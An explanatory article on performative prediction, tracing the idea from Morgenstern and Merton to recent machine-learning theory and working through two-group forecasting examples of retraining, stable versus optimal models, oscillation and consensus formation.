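# Performative prediction: feedback loops between AI models and the populations they learn from

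## How a model changes the people whose data it learns from

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it has to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose software rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank then charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Practitioners usually treat such changes in the data as a nuisance and respond by fitting a new model to newer data, but deploying the new model changes the data again. Researchers study whether this cycle settles down and whether the model it settles on is a good one. Another question is whether a model that millions of people consult about matters of opinion leaves them thinking more alike.

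### One turn of the loop

Suppose many people ask a chat assistant, a language model that answers questions in conversation, whether their city should charge drivers for entering the centre. The assistant is a *model*, a rule that turns an input (the question) into an output (the answer). The rule depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, which the theory writes as θ. Developers train the model by searching for parameters that give a low *loss*, a number that is lower the better the model's outputs fit the training examples. A language model is first trained on passages that people have written, and the loss measures how poorly it guesses each next word. Developers then adjust the model with ratings, in which people mark the answers they prefer. The answer about the charge therefore indirectly reflects what people had already written about such schemes and which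 answers the raters had liked.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people read that answer and 2% of them come away somewhat more supportive of the charge. Those 20,000 people will later say and choose slightly different things than they otherwise would have, and the difference can reach the assistant's successor in three ways. They post comments and articles, which developers may collect as web text. They rate answers, and may well prefer ones that support the charge. They also keep talking to the assistant, so their new opinions reach any developer that trains on its logs. The assistant may also have written some of the web text itself, so a user who pastes its paragraph into a forum changes the data even if no one has changed their mind.

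The developer's second collection of data therefore comes from a different *distribution*. A distribution is how often each kind of example turns up in a population, such as the share of posts about the charge that favour it. *Retraining* means fitting the best model to the data produced under the last deployed model, deploying it, and repeating. A model is a *fixed point* if retraining on the data produced under it returns the same model, so the developer has no reason to change it. There is no feedback loop if the answer doesn't influence readers, or if the developer trains only on text older than the assistant.

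Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe such loops as coupled systems. The AI system's outputs affect each user's internal state (preferences, attention), and what the users then do becomes the system's next input. In one of their toy examples, a viewer's attention halves at each step and then rises by the quality of the video just shown, while watching time equals quality multiplied by attention. If the viewer starts with attention 1 and every video has quality 1, watching time goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. It rises even though the recommender does the same thing every time, because the viewer's attention also depends on earlier videos.

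The basic theory of performative prediction leaves out that history and does not follow individuals. It has a single rule, the *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the population data that result from deploying a given model. If the same model is deployed in March and again in September, the map gives the same data both times. This is a strong simplification for opinions, which people keep and build on, and a good deal of later work is aimed at relaxing it.

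### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A prediction can push people towards the predicted outcome or away from it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives recommended videos as an example of the self-fulfilling kind. When a platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click and watch. Traffic forecasts can be self-negating, as when a service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it, and the route fills up.

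The two kinds look different when a developer checks the model against new data. Wrong traffic forecasts show up as errors, but clicks on a recommended video make the recommendation look correct, even if the visitor would have been just as happy watching something else.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A model that gives a patient a high chance of dying can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A model that flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. The recorded outcomes make the mortality model look accurate and the readmission model look inaccurate, even though the readmission model helped its patient. Worse, a new model trained on the readmission records, without data on who received follow-up care, would tend to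 rate such patients as low-risk.

### From Morgenstern to machine learning

Economists and sociologists studied how predictions can change what they predict long before anyone trained a model on web text. Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, argued in his 1928 habilitation thesis that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that a forecast published with authority would itself cause economic activity, which would alter the outcome being forecast.

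Twenty years later, Merton (1948) named one half of the problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank, making the rumour true. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. Merton reserved the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that is false at the outset, and he warned that the prophet will later cite events as proof that he was right all along. He mentioned the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

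Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year on election forecasts, asked whether a forecast can change what happens and still come true. Morgenstern had answered no. If ŷ is the published forecast, as a share between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) is the outcome once people have heard it, the forecast comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ. The outcome is also a share, so a forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then the error must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true.

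For instance, suppose that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. If a published poll puts her above 50%, some of her supporters stay at home, and she loses a fifth of a point for every point above 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, she will get 58%. The pollster would have to publish 58⅓% to be exactly right.

The argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. To find it, the pollster had to know about the fifth of a point. More generally, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters need to know the whole response function, including how far the public believes them, and may never learn it. Grunberg (1986) himself claimed only, in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction at least one correct prediction "conceptually" exists. But Jordan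 (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had already found that in his model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

There can also be more than one correct forecast. In Merton's story, "the bank will survive" and "the bank will fail" both come true if every depositor believes them, and continuity does not determine which one. Palacio-Vera attributes this to how people respond to each other: depositors in a run do what they expect others to do, whereas drivers avoiding a jam do the opposite. He finds that in a population like the depositors, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even where no correct private forecast was possible, and that the forecaster's main obstacle is credibility. Opinion on a public policy probably involves some of both behaviors, but to the extent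 that people like to side with their own group, it is closer to the depositors' behavior.

For decades, standard machine-learning theory left out these effects by assuming a fixed source of data that no model could affect. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution with D(θ), which depends on the model's parameters θ, and kept the rest of the theory. This extended the old question to a much wider setting. A forecaster in 1954 published one number about a price or an election, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person from recorded facts about that person. The model can change those facts as well as the outcome. For example, applicants who know how a lender scores them may adjust their applications. The theory also does not assume that the model would predict perfectly if nobody acted on its predictions.

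When perfect prediction is impossible, a model can be *performatively stable* without being *performatively optimal*, a distinction the economists did not need. A stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, while an optimal model has the lowest loss of all models once each model's own effect on the data is counted. Perdomo and colleagues gave conditions under which retraining leads to a stable model, and showed that retraining can fail to settle if any one of them is missing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that a developer can reach a low loss either by learning what people are like or by steering them into becoming easier to predict, and that the loss alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

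### Two groups and a forecast

A small example, adapted from a biased coin in the paper by Perdomo and colleagues, is enough to show most of this. Two groups of equal size, A and B, answer yes or no to a policy. With no model in use, 70% of group A and 30% of group B say yes. A model then publishes a forecast for each group, which puts A at some distance θ above one half and B at the same distance below it. People hear the forecast for their group, and some of them go along with it:

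- share of group A saying yes = 0.5 + s + βθ
- share of group B saying yes = 0.5 − s − βθ

Here s is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and it equals 0.2. The *feedback strength* β is how far the outcome moves when the forecast moves by one unit. In this example it is 0.25, so each one-point change in the forecast moves opinion by a quarter of a point.

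The developer first forecasts that 70% of group A and 30% of group B will say yes, which fits the population before the model influences it, so θ is 0.2. After the developer publishes this forecast, 75% of group A and 25% of group B say yes. The forecast was right when it was made, but it is now off by five points in both groups. Retraining on the new answers gives a forecast of 75% and 25%, which moves opinion another 1.25 points in each group.

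People in this example move away from an even split, in the direction the forecast leans, so a forecast of 70% takes a group that already stood at 70% up to 75%. If they moved towards the published figure instead, a correct forecast would leave them where they were and the loop would stop on its first turn. The example therefore assumes a bandwagon effect, and a negative β would make the forecast self-negating, like the pollster's above. The example also shows that "more uniform" is ambiguous. Opinion within each group has become more one-sided, but the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 50, and the share of yes in the whole population is still one half.

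### What each kind of evidence can establish

The value of 0.25 for β in the example is an assumption. Theory can't determine how large β is for a real assistant and real voters, and this is its main limit. A theorem can show what must follow if people respond in a stated way, for example that retraining settles down when the response is weak enough. Such theorems are useful because they identify which quantity researchers need to measure.

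Simulations can include people who differ from one another, remember, and talk among themselves, whereas equations that include these features soon become too hard to solve. But the programmer still has to choose the rule by which the simulated people respond. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, tested their theory by starting with a real data set and then simulating the reaction to the classifier. Such a study can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect and how the effect varies with the settings, but not whether real people follow the chosen rule.

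Showing that a model's output changes people requires experiments in which a researcher decides at random who sees it. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) considers experiments the strongest proof that a false or arbitrary belief can make itself true. He also argues that they give a lower bound on the effect, because beliefs are hard to manipulate on purpose. His example is an operation for angina that at first relieved pain impressively. Comparison with sham surgery later showed that the operation was physically useless, but the sham produced a weaker placebo response than enthusiastic surgeons had. The lower bound may not carry over to chat assistants, because a participant paid to read an answer may attend to it more closely than someone who asks in passing, which would inflate the estimate. Experiments also tend to cover only the link from output to person and to end well before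 the model is retrained.

Observing deployed systems can capture the whole feedback loop at its real size, but it is hard to tell what caused a change. If group A moves from 70% to 75% in the year after a model's launch, the model may have caused the shift, or a newspaper campaign may have caused it while the model merely tracked it. Fybish and Susnjak call the first kind of shift endogenous and the second exogenous. Biggs's test for separating them is to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. Without random assignment, a researcher can only approximate the answer. Sometimes there is a historical case in which the belief was certainly false, as with Ponzi schemes, where the investment could not have earned anything. Otherwise, researchers can use records over time, as a group in Michigan did when they used teachers' expectations to explain pupils'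 later performance while holding earlier performance constant. Doing the same for a chat assistant would require people's opinions before and after, and a record of who had asked it what. The company that runs the assistant is much better placed to collect that record than anyone outside it.

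## Theory: stable models and optimal models when feedback is weak

A developer who retrains compares models on the data at hand. Those data came from the last model deployed, and the next model will produce data of its own, so the theory needs a notation that keeps the two models apart. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the population that results from deploying model φ. When both are the same model, this average is the *performative risk*, the loss that the developer actually gets after deployment:

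- PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain, a performative utterance such as "I apologize" does something instead of describing something. Stable and optimal models now have exact definitions:

- θ_PS is performatively stable if Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) for every model θ
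- θ_PO is performatively optimal if Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every model θ

The first line evaluates every alternative model on the population that the stable model produced, while the second evaluates each model on the population that it would produce itself. The optimal model therefore never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but in general neither property implies the other.

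A developer can check stability with existing data by retraining and seeing whether the result is the same model. Optimality is much harder to check because it depends on how people would have responded to models that nobody deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the developer never sees data that contradict it, even though a better model may exist.

### Solving the two-group example

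In the example of groups A and B, let X be +1 for a member of group A and −1 for a member of group B. Both groups then fit on one line each for outcome and forecast:

- share saying yes = 1/2 + (s + βθ)X
- forecast = 1/2 + θX

As before, s is 0.2 and β is 0.25. The loss is the squared error, so if an answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 when the person says yes and 0.49 when the person says no. Under this loss, the best forecast for a group is the share of the group that says yes, so retraining replaces θ with s + βθ. Starting from θ = 0, which forecasts 50% for everyone and influences nobody, retraining gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625, 0.2656 and so on. These values converge to the point where θ = s + βθ, which is s/(1 − β), or about 0.267. At that point, the developer's forecast that 76.7% of group A will say yes matches the share that does.

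To find the optimal model, one has to write out the performative risk. It has two parts. The forecast can miss the true share, which costs the square of the miss. And even a perfect forecast of the share can't tell which individuals will say yes, which costs the share times one minus the share. Both groups contribute equally, so

- PR(θ) = [θ − (s + βθ)]² + [1/4 − (s + βθ)²] = 1/4 − 2sθ + (1 − 2β)θ²

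When β is below one half, this is an upward-opening parabola with its lowest point at s/(1 − 2β), which is 0.4. The optimal model forecasts 90% for group A, and 80% of the group say yes.

| Model | Forecast for A | Share of A saying yes | Cost of missing the share | Cost of not knowing individuals | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even forecast (θ = 0) | 50% | 70% | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
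| First retraining (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 75% | 0.003 | 0.188 | 0.190 |
| Stable (θ = 0.267) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.4) | 90% | 80% | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.170 |

The optimal forecast has the lowest loss even though it is wrong by ten points. The developer makes each group more one-sided by exaggerating how one-sided it is, and one-sided groups are easier to predict. This greater predictability lowers the loss by 0.019, which is more than the 0.010 that the error adds.

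Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put their distinction between learning and steering into a formula. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a candidate to replace it, then

- PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term, learning, is how well the candidate model fits current conditions. The bracketed term, steering, is how much the loss changes because the population moves. Suppose the developer in the example is using the stable model and considers switching to the optimal one, which forecasts 90%. On the current population, the switch would raise the risk from 0.179 to 0.197. Ordinary retraining takes only the first term into account, so it would reject the optimal model. But deploying that model shifts the population, which lowers the risk by 0.027, to 0.170.

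For the same reason, retraining moves a developer away from the optimal model. A developer who deployed it would see 80% of group A say yes and would correct the forecast to 80%. Then 77.5% would say yes, and further corrections would bring the forecast back to 76.7%. Each correction makes the forecast more accurate but raises the loss. To stay at the optimum, the developer has to keep publishing a forecast they know is false.

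A developer can gain from steering because a yes-or-no outcome becomes less uncertain as its share approaches 0% or 100%. If people instead named the charge they would accept, in euros, and the forecast changed the average but not the spread, the part of the loss that comes from the spread would be the same for every model. The forecast that matched the resulting average would then have the lowest loss, so the stable and optimal models would be the same. How much a developer gains from steering therefore depends on what the model predicts, how the loss scores it, and how strongly people respond.

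In the two-group example, the gain rises quickly as the response gets stronger. If β is 0.3 instead of 0.25, the stable forecast for group A rises by only two points, to 78.6%, but the optimal forecast rises to 100%, even though only 85% of the group will then say yes.

### Why retraining settles down

In the example, each retraining shrinks the distance between the developer's model and the stable model to a quarter of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance shrinks in a similar way whenever three conditions hold, one on the distribution map, one on the curvature of the loss, and one on how the loss changes when the data change.

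- Sensitivity: if two models differ by a distance d, the populations they produce differ by at most εd.
- Strong convexity: on any fixed population, a model at distance d from the best fit has a loss at least (γ/2)d² higher than the best fit.
- Smoothness: when an example in the data moves by one unit, the slope of the loss in the model's parameters changes by at most L. The same limit L applies when the parameters move by one unit.

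The distance between populations is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if each were a pile of earth. Work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. In the two-group example, raising θ by 0.1 turns 2.5% of group A from no to yes and 2.5% of group B from yes to no. This moves 2.5% of the whole population by one unit, so ε equals β.

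If ε is smaller than γ/L, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εL/γ)^k times the original distance.

If two models are a distance d apart, the populations they produce are at most εd apart. At any given parameters, the slope of the average loss therefore differs between the two populations by at most Lεd. At the first population's best fit, the slope of its own average loss is zero, so the slope for the second population is at most Lεd there. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the second population's best fit is at most Lεd/γ away from the first's. Retraining on these populations therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εL/γ. If that factor is below one, retraining is a contraction, and repeating it from any starting point converges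 to the same model, which retraining leaves unchanged.

In the example, γ and L are both 2, so the factor is 0.25, and the sequence converges at exactly this rate. Starting from a forecast of 50%, the developer gets within about a tenth of a percentage point of the stable model in four rounds.

"Weak feedback" therefore has a precise meaning, but the same public response can be weak for one loss and strong for another because the limit γ/L depends on the loss. The guarantee also requires all three conditions, and chat assistants don't meet the requirement of strong convexity, since the training loss of a large neural network is not even convex in its parameters. For them, the theorem only suggests how the feedback loop might behave.

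Real developers also see only a sample of the population. With samples, Perdomo and colleagues proved only that retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there, and they needed ε to be below half the earlier limit. The sample size in their proof grows as (1/(εδ))^m, where δ is the size of the neighbourhood and m is how many numbers describe each example. If each example is a person described by dozens of facts, the proof requires far more data than anyone has. The proof covers the worst case, so retraining may well need less data in practice.

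### How far the stable model can be from the optimal one

Perdomo and colleagues also put a limit on the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

- distance between θ_PO and θ_PS ≤ 2L_z ε/γ

Here L_z is the most the loss itself can change when an example in the data moves by one unit. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one, a distance d away, raises the loss on the stable model's population by at least (γ/2)d². The move also shifts the population by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most L_z εd. The optimal model's performative risk can't be higher than the stable model's, so (γ/2)d² can be at most L_z εd, which means d can be at most 2L_z ε/γ.

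In the two-group example, L_z is 1 as long as forecasts stay between 0% and 100%. The limit is then 0.25, and the actual distance is 0.13.

To observe this on less artificial data, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using the records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring data set. About 45% of these people had defaulted. The simulated applicants could adjust three of the ten facts recorded about them: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. Each applicant changed these in the direction that lowered the predicted risk, by an amount proportional to ε. The recorded default outcomes stayed the same. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small, but never settled when ε was large. In a version with only two adjustable facts, the stable model was close to the optimal one.

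The simulated applicants responded to the bank by changing their applications but not their conduct, so they poorly represent people whose opinions change.

### Stable models with the worst possible loss

A fixed point can be a bad outcome even under weak feedback, although 2L_z ε/γ shrinks as ε does. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case that satisfies the theorem's conditions for convergence, but in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

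In the simplest version of the construction, a model is a single number θ, and deploying it sets every data point to εθ. The loss on a data point z is −Lθz + (γ/2)θ². The first term rewards agreement between the model and the data, and the second penalizes large values of θ. Substituting εθ for z gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εL)θ². When ε is above γ/(2L), this risk falls as θ moves away from zero, so zero is the worst choice. Yet zero is the only stable model, and retraining converges to it whenever ε is below γ/L.

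Suppose γ and L are 1, ε is 0.75, and θ ranges from −10 to 10. A developer who starts at 10 has a performative risk of −25, the lowest possible. Retraining moves θ to 7.5, then 5.6, while the risk rises to −14, then −8, and both approach zero. Each round lowers the loss on the population the previous model produced but raises the risk after deployment. The limit on the distance between the stable and optimal models is too loose to help here, because L_z is 10, which makes the limit 15, and no model is more than 10 away from the stable one. With a wider range for θ, the risk at the stable point can exceed the lowest possible risk by as much as one likes.

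The same thing happens in the two-group example if the groups have no opinions of their own (s = 0) and the feedback strength is 0.75. A forecast of 100% for group A makes 87.5% of it say yes, with a performative risk of 0.125. Retraining lowers the forecast to 87.5%, then 78.1%, and eventually 50%. Both groups then get the same forecast, and the risk is 0.25, the highest risk of any forecast.

Miller and colleagues describe another case, in which each outcome is random, with an average equal to the prediction and a spread equal to that average. For example, suppose a tutoring service predicts how many hours each pupil will study, and pupils on average study exactly as long as predicted. Every set of predictions is then stable, because the resulting data match it on average. The only optimal set predicts zero hours for everyone, since nobody then studies and the predictions have no error.

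That case is also a reason not to treat the optimal model as the good outcome. Optimality is defined only by the developer's loss, and a pupil would surely prefer almost any of the models that are stable but not optimal.

Retraining won't find the optimal model, but a developer can sometimes search for it directly. Miller and colleagues proved that, under a further condition on the distribution map, the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2L), half the limit for retraining. A developer who keeps reducing the risk then won't get stuck at a model that is only better than similar ones. One way to do this is to deploy slightly different versions and keep moving towards those with the lower measured loss. A developer could do this without intending to steer anyone, or even knowing that people were responding, and still arrive at the forecast of 90% in the two-group example.

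The other way to find the optimal model is to estimate how the data respond to deployment, then calculate the optimum. Miller and colleagues studied this for cases where the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters. Their procedure deploys a series of randomly chosen models, measures how the data move, and optimizes using the estimated response. In the two-group example, two deployments are enough. The yes-share was 0.2 above one half when θ was 0 and 0.25 above one half when θ was 0.2, so β is (0.25 − 0.2)/0.2, or 0.25. This estimate is correct only if nothing else changed opinion between the two deployments.

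Miller and colleagues tried both approaches on the simulated bank and compared them with two methods for finding stable models. Even with ε at 0.0001, the methods for finding the optimum produced clearly more accurate classifiers, which is surprising for such weak feedback. Some of the gap may come from how well each algorithm searched rather than from the stable model itself. With ε at 100, far beyond what their theorem covers, estimating the response first still worked nearly as well, but trial and error failed despite extensive tuning.

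### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

The economists of the 1950s wanted a public forecast that comes true, which is a weaker goal than the lowest loss. They showed that such a forecast exists if the response to it is continuous. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) showed that a forecaster can always find such forecasts in practice, even if the response is discontinuous, and without knowing the response beforehand.

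He requires *multicalibration*, which is stricter than requiring the average forecast to equal the average outcome. Among people who receive a forecast of 70%, about 70% should say yes, and the same should hold within each group on a list chosen in advance, such as the young or the residents of the centre.

The method uses algorithms from research on forecasting against an opponent. In each round the forecaster commits to a rule, and the opponent, who can see the forecast, picks the outcome. The algorithms keep the errors averaging out to nearly zero whatever the opponent does, so they also work when the opponent is a population that reacts to forecasts, which is usually less hostile. The forecaster plays n rounds against the real population, keeps all n rules, and then picks one at random for each new forecast. The average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as it would if nobody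 reacted.

Choosing the forecast at random removes the need for continuity. Suppose everyone says yes if the forecast is below 50% and no if it is 50% or more. Then no single forecast comes true. A forecaster who picks 49.9% or 50.1% by tossing a coin will see yes half the time, so the forecasts are right on average. But they are useless, because anyone who knew which figure was chosen could predict the outcome with certainty.

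This partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection that forecasters may never learn how the public responds, because Perdomo's forecaster needs only to observe outcomes. His proof assumes that forecasts leave people's recorded characteristics unchanged, and that each person's outcome depends on that person's own characteristics and forecast. The second assumption excludes bank runs and most of politics, where people also respond to one another.

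Perdomo then shows that such accuracy alone does not make forecasts useful. When outcomes are yes or no, multicalibrated forecasts are also performatively stable, provided the list of checks is rich enough to cover the rival models. On these checks, the outcomes look like random draws from the forecasts, so no rival on the list can fit them better. But forecasts can pass every such check while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the highest performative risk available. In the two-group example with s at 0 and β at 0.75, a forecast of 50% for everyone is exactly right in both groups, but it doesn't help predict who will answer yes, and every other forecast would have a lower loss.

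Whether that is a bad result depends on what the forecast is for. The 50% forecast is honest and leaves people as they were, while the others score better because they create a division between two groups that had none. Perdomo judges forecasts here by predictive accuracy alone, and he says part of the problem lies in the choice of loss.

### What minimizing performative risk does to a population

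*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer who minimizes performative risk for a yes-or-no outcome affects the population. It measures *bias*, the gap between the forecast and the outcome that follows, and *shift*, how far the outcome moves from where it would have been with no model.

Their population responds differently from groups A and B. With positive feedback, the share saying yes is a weighted average of the forecast and the share that would have said yes anyway. A correct forecast therefore doesn't change opinion, and there is no bandwagon effect like the one in the two-group example. If 76.7% of people would say yes without a forecast and the forecast has a weight of 0.25, a developer who retrains will forecast 76.7% and 76.7% will say yes, so bias and shift are both zero.

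The developer who minimizes performative risk still forecasts 90%, and 80% say yes. The bias is ten points and the shift is a little over three. These figures match those at the optimum of the two-group example because the formulas are the same. Here they show that the developer has an incentive to steer the population even without the bandwagon assumption, although the drift under retraining disappears.

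When feedback is negative, meaning that people move away from the forecast, a developer who anticipates the response shifts opinion less than one who doesn't. The reverse is true when people follow forecasts. Suppose 70% would say yes unprompted and the weight is −0.25. If a developer forecasts 70% based on past data, only 60% say yes. The optimal forecast is 60%, and 62.5% then say yes, so the forecast is closer to the outcome and opinion shifts by 7.5 points instead of 10. With further retraining, the first developer's forecast settles at 62% and matches the outcome, but opinion still shifts by 8 points, slightly more than under the optimal forecast.

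Tsoy and colleagues illustrate the positive case with a company that estimates how well its own drug works. Belief in a drug can add a placebo effect, so an exaggerated estimate makes the drug cure more people. But if every company exaggerates, doctors will find it harder to tell which drug is best. Bias and shift can therefore have opposite effects on people, and neither one determines whether they are better off.

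Their results assume that people respond in proportion to the forecast, which they defend as an approximation when the forecast's influence is weak. They also mostly assume that the developer knows how strong the response is. In simulations without that knowledge, the developer experimented on the population for the first four rounds by publishing extreme forecasts at random. It then used the resulting estimate of the response, and soon arrived at the biased forecasts that the theory predicts.

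Tsoy and colleagues also consider a developer who updates so fast that each forecast is scored on a population still responding to the previous one. If only one round counts, the developer has no reason to steer the population, because the forecast can't affect the data used to score it, and the best forecast is the accurate one. If the next round also counts, the developer accepts some error in the first round to make the population more predictable in the second.

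## Theory: what retraining does when the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem covers only populations whose sensitivity ε is below γ/L. Above that limit, retraining may still converge, but it can also oscillate forever, move to an extreme, or end at a model that depends on where it started.

### Endless oscillation

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of a loop that never settles. The model is a single forecast between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. If the forecast is below one half, the outcome is 1 for everyone. Otherwise it is 0. A developer who deploys a forecast of 1 sees only zeros and retrains to 0. That forecast produces only ones, so the developer retrains to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Each model has a loss of 1, the highest possible, while a constant forecast of one half would have a loss of 0.25. No stable model exists, because the outcome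 jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and so never equals the forecast.

A continuous response always has a fixed point, but retraining may still fail to reach it. If people in the two-group example move strongly against the forecast, with β at −1.25, a forecast of 58.9% for group A would come true. But a developer who starts from 50% and keeps retraining will forecast 70%, 45%, 76%, 37%, 86% and 25%, overshooting the stable forecast by more each time, and will then alternate between 100% and 7.5%.

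For each condition of their theorem, Perdomo and colleagues constructed a case that violates only that one and in which retraining never settles.

"Performative Prediction" gives an example in which retraining never settles because the loss is not strongly convex. The model θ is a number from −1 to 1, the outcome is εθ for some positive ε, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times the model. If a developer deploys any positive θ, the outcome is slightly positive, so the lowest loss is at −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, which moves the lowest loss to 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. On a fixed data set, a lack of strong convexity usually just makes the best model slower to find.

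In the case without smoothness, the loss has a sharp corner, so the best fit can jump a long way when the data change. Retraining then alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), again for any ε.

These worst cases show that no weaker set of conditions of this kind could guarantee convergence for every population, but retraining may still converge in a particular population that violates the conditions.

### Runaway growth

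The remaining case violates the limit on ε. The outcome is 1 + βθ and the loss is the squared error, so retraining replaces θ with 1 + βθ. If β is exactly 1, θ grows by 1 every round and no stable model exists. If β is 2, there is a stable model at −1, but retraining moves any nearby θ further away from it. Starting at 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15, and starting at −1.1 gives −1.2, −1.4 and −1.8.

In the two-group example, the forecasts stop moving once they reach 0% or 100%, because a share of a population can't go beyond those limits. With β at 1.25, the forecast for group A goes from 50% to 70%, 95% and then 100%. Everyone in group A then says yes and everyone in group B says no, exactly as forecast. This model is stable, and it is also optimal because its loss is zero, even though 30% of each group would have given the other answer without a model.

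### A consensus that depends on the starting point

If people respond strongly to changes in the prediction near the middle of the scale but weakly near the ends, there may be several stable models. For example, let f be a model's estimate of average opinion on a policy, from −1 (everyone is fully against it) to 1 (everyone is fully in favour). Suppose that after people hear the estimate, their average opinion becomes tanh(2f). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero.

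This is a simple model of a self-reinforcing consensus. Near zero, tanh(2f) is about 2f, so a reported lean produces a lean twice as large. This could happen if undecided people take the reported lean as evidence, or like to be on the winning side. The curve flattens near the ends because people who already agree can't agree much more.

With squared error as the loss, retraining replaces f with tanh(2f). If the first estimate is 0.1, the next ones are 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and they level off at 0.96. Starting from −0.1 leads to −0.96 instead.

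The fixed points are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. Near 0, each round doubles the distance from 0, so an evenly divided population stays evenly divided only if the estimate is exactly right. Near 0.96, each round shrinks the distance from 0.96 to about a sixth of what it was.

Chance can therefore decide which consensus forms. If a developer polls 100 people from an evenly divided population, and each answers −1 or 1, sampling error alone will typically move the average about 0.1 away from zero. Once opinion has reached 0.96, the model fits the data, and the developer can't tell from the data that the opposite consensus was just as possible.

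The people in this example have no lean of their own, but giving them a favourable one doesn't necessarily prevent a hostile consensus. Suppose the response is tanh(2f + 0.2), so that their lean, meaning their average opinion when the model reports an even split, is about 0.2 in favour. A first estimate of −0.3 still leads to −0.38, −0.51, −0.67 and eventually −0.93. The hostile consensus disappears only if the lean is stronger than about 0.49.

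### The stable signal principle

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, comes to a more reassuring conclusion about strong feedback. His main example is again a video platform whose predictions are self-fulfilling, but here the model predicts how long people will watch. The average watching time for a video is

- αf* + βf

where f* is a stable signal such as the video's quality, f is the model's prediction, and α is the strength of the signal. The product αf* plays the role that s had in the two-group example. With squared error, retraining gives the linear recursion

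- next f = αf* + β × current f

If β is between −1 and 1, the predictions converge to αf*/(1 − β), which ranks the videos by quality. If β is above 1, the formula is negative, so the only stable model ranks the videos in reverse order of quality, and retraining moves away from it. Errors in the first model then grow as fast as the signal. For example, if α is 1 and β is 2, the predictions end up proportional to an equal mix of the signal and the first model's predictions.

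Hardt's remedy is *normalization*, in which the developer rescales all the predictions by the same factor after each retraining so that their overall size is always 1. This loses nothing if the platform only needs a ranking. It also stops the model's influence from growing, while the signal is added again every round.

To measure progress, treat the predictions for all videos as an arrow with one coordinate per video, and let φ be the angle between this arrow and the signal. An angle of 0° means the model matches the signal in everything but scale, and 90° means it is unrelated to it. Hardt proved that for any positive α and any β that is not negative, after t rounds

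- tan(φ/2) ≤ (β/(α + β))^t × its starting value

The only starting point he has to exclude is the exact opposite of the signal.

Hardt considers a platform on which clicks depend 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on quality. The factor is then 0.9 per round, so tan(φ/2) falls to 1% of its starting value in about 44 rounds. A model that started 90° from the signal would then be about 1° from it. If the platform retrains once a month, this takes almost four years. The model can rank videos correctly sooner. If two videos have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, and the first model swaps these two numbers, the seventh retraining ranks the better video first.

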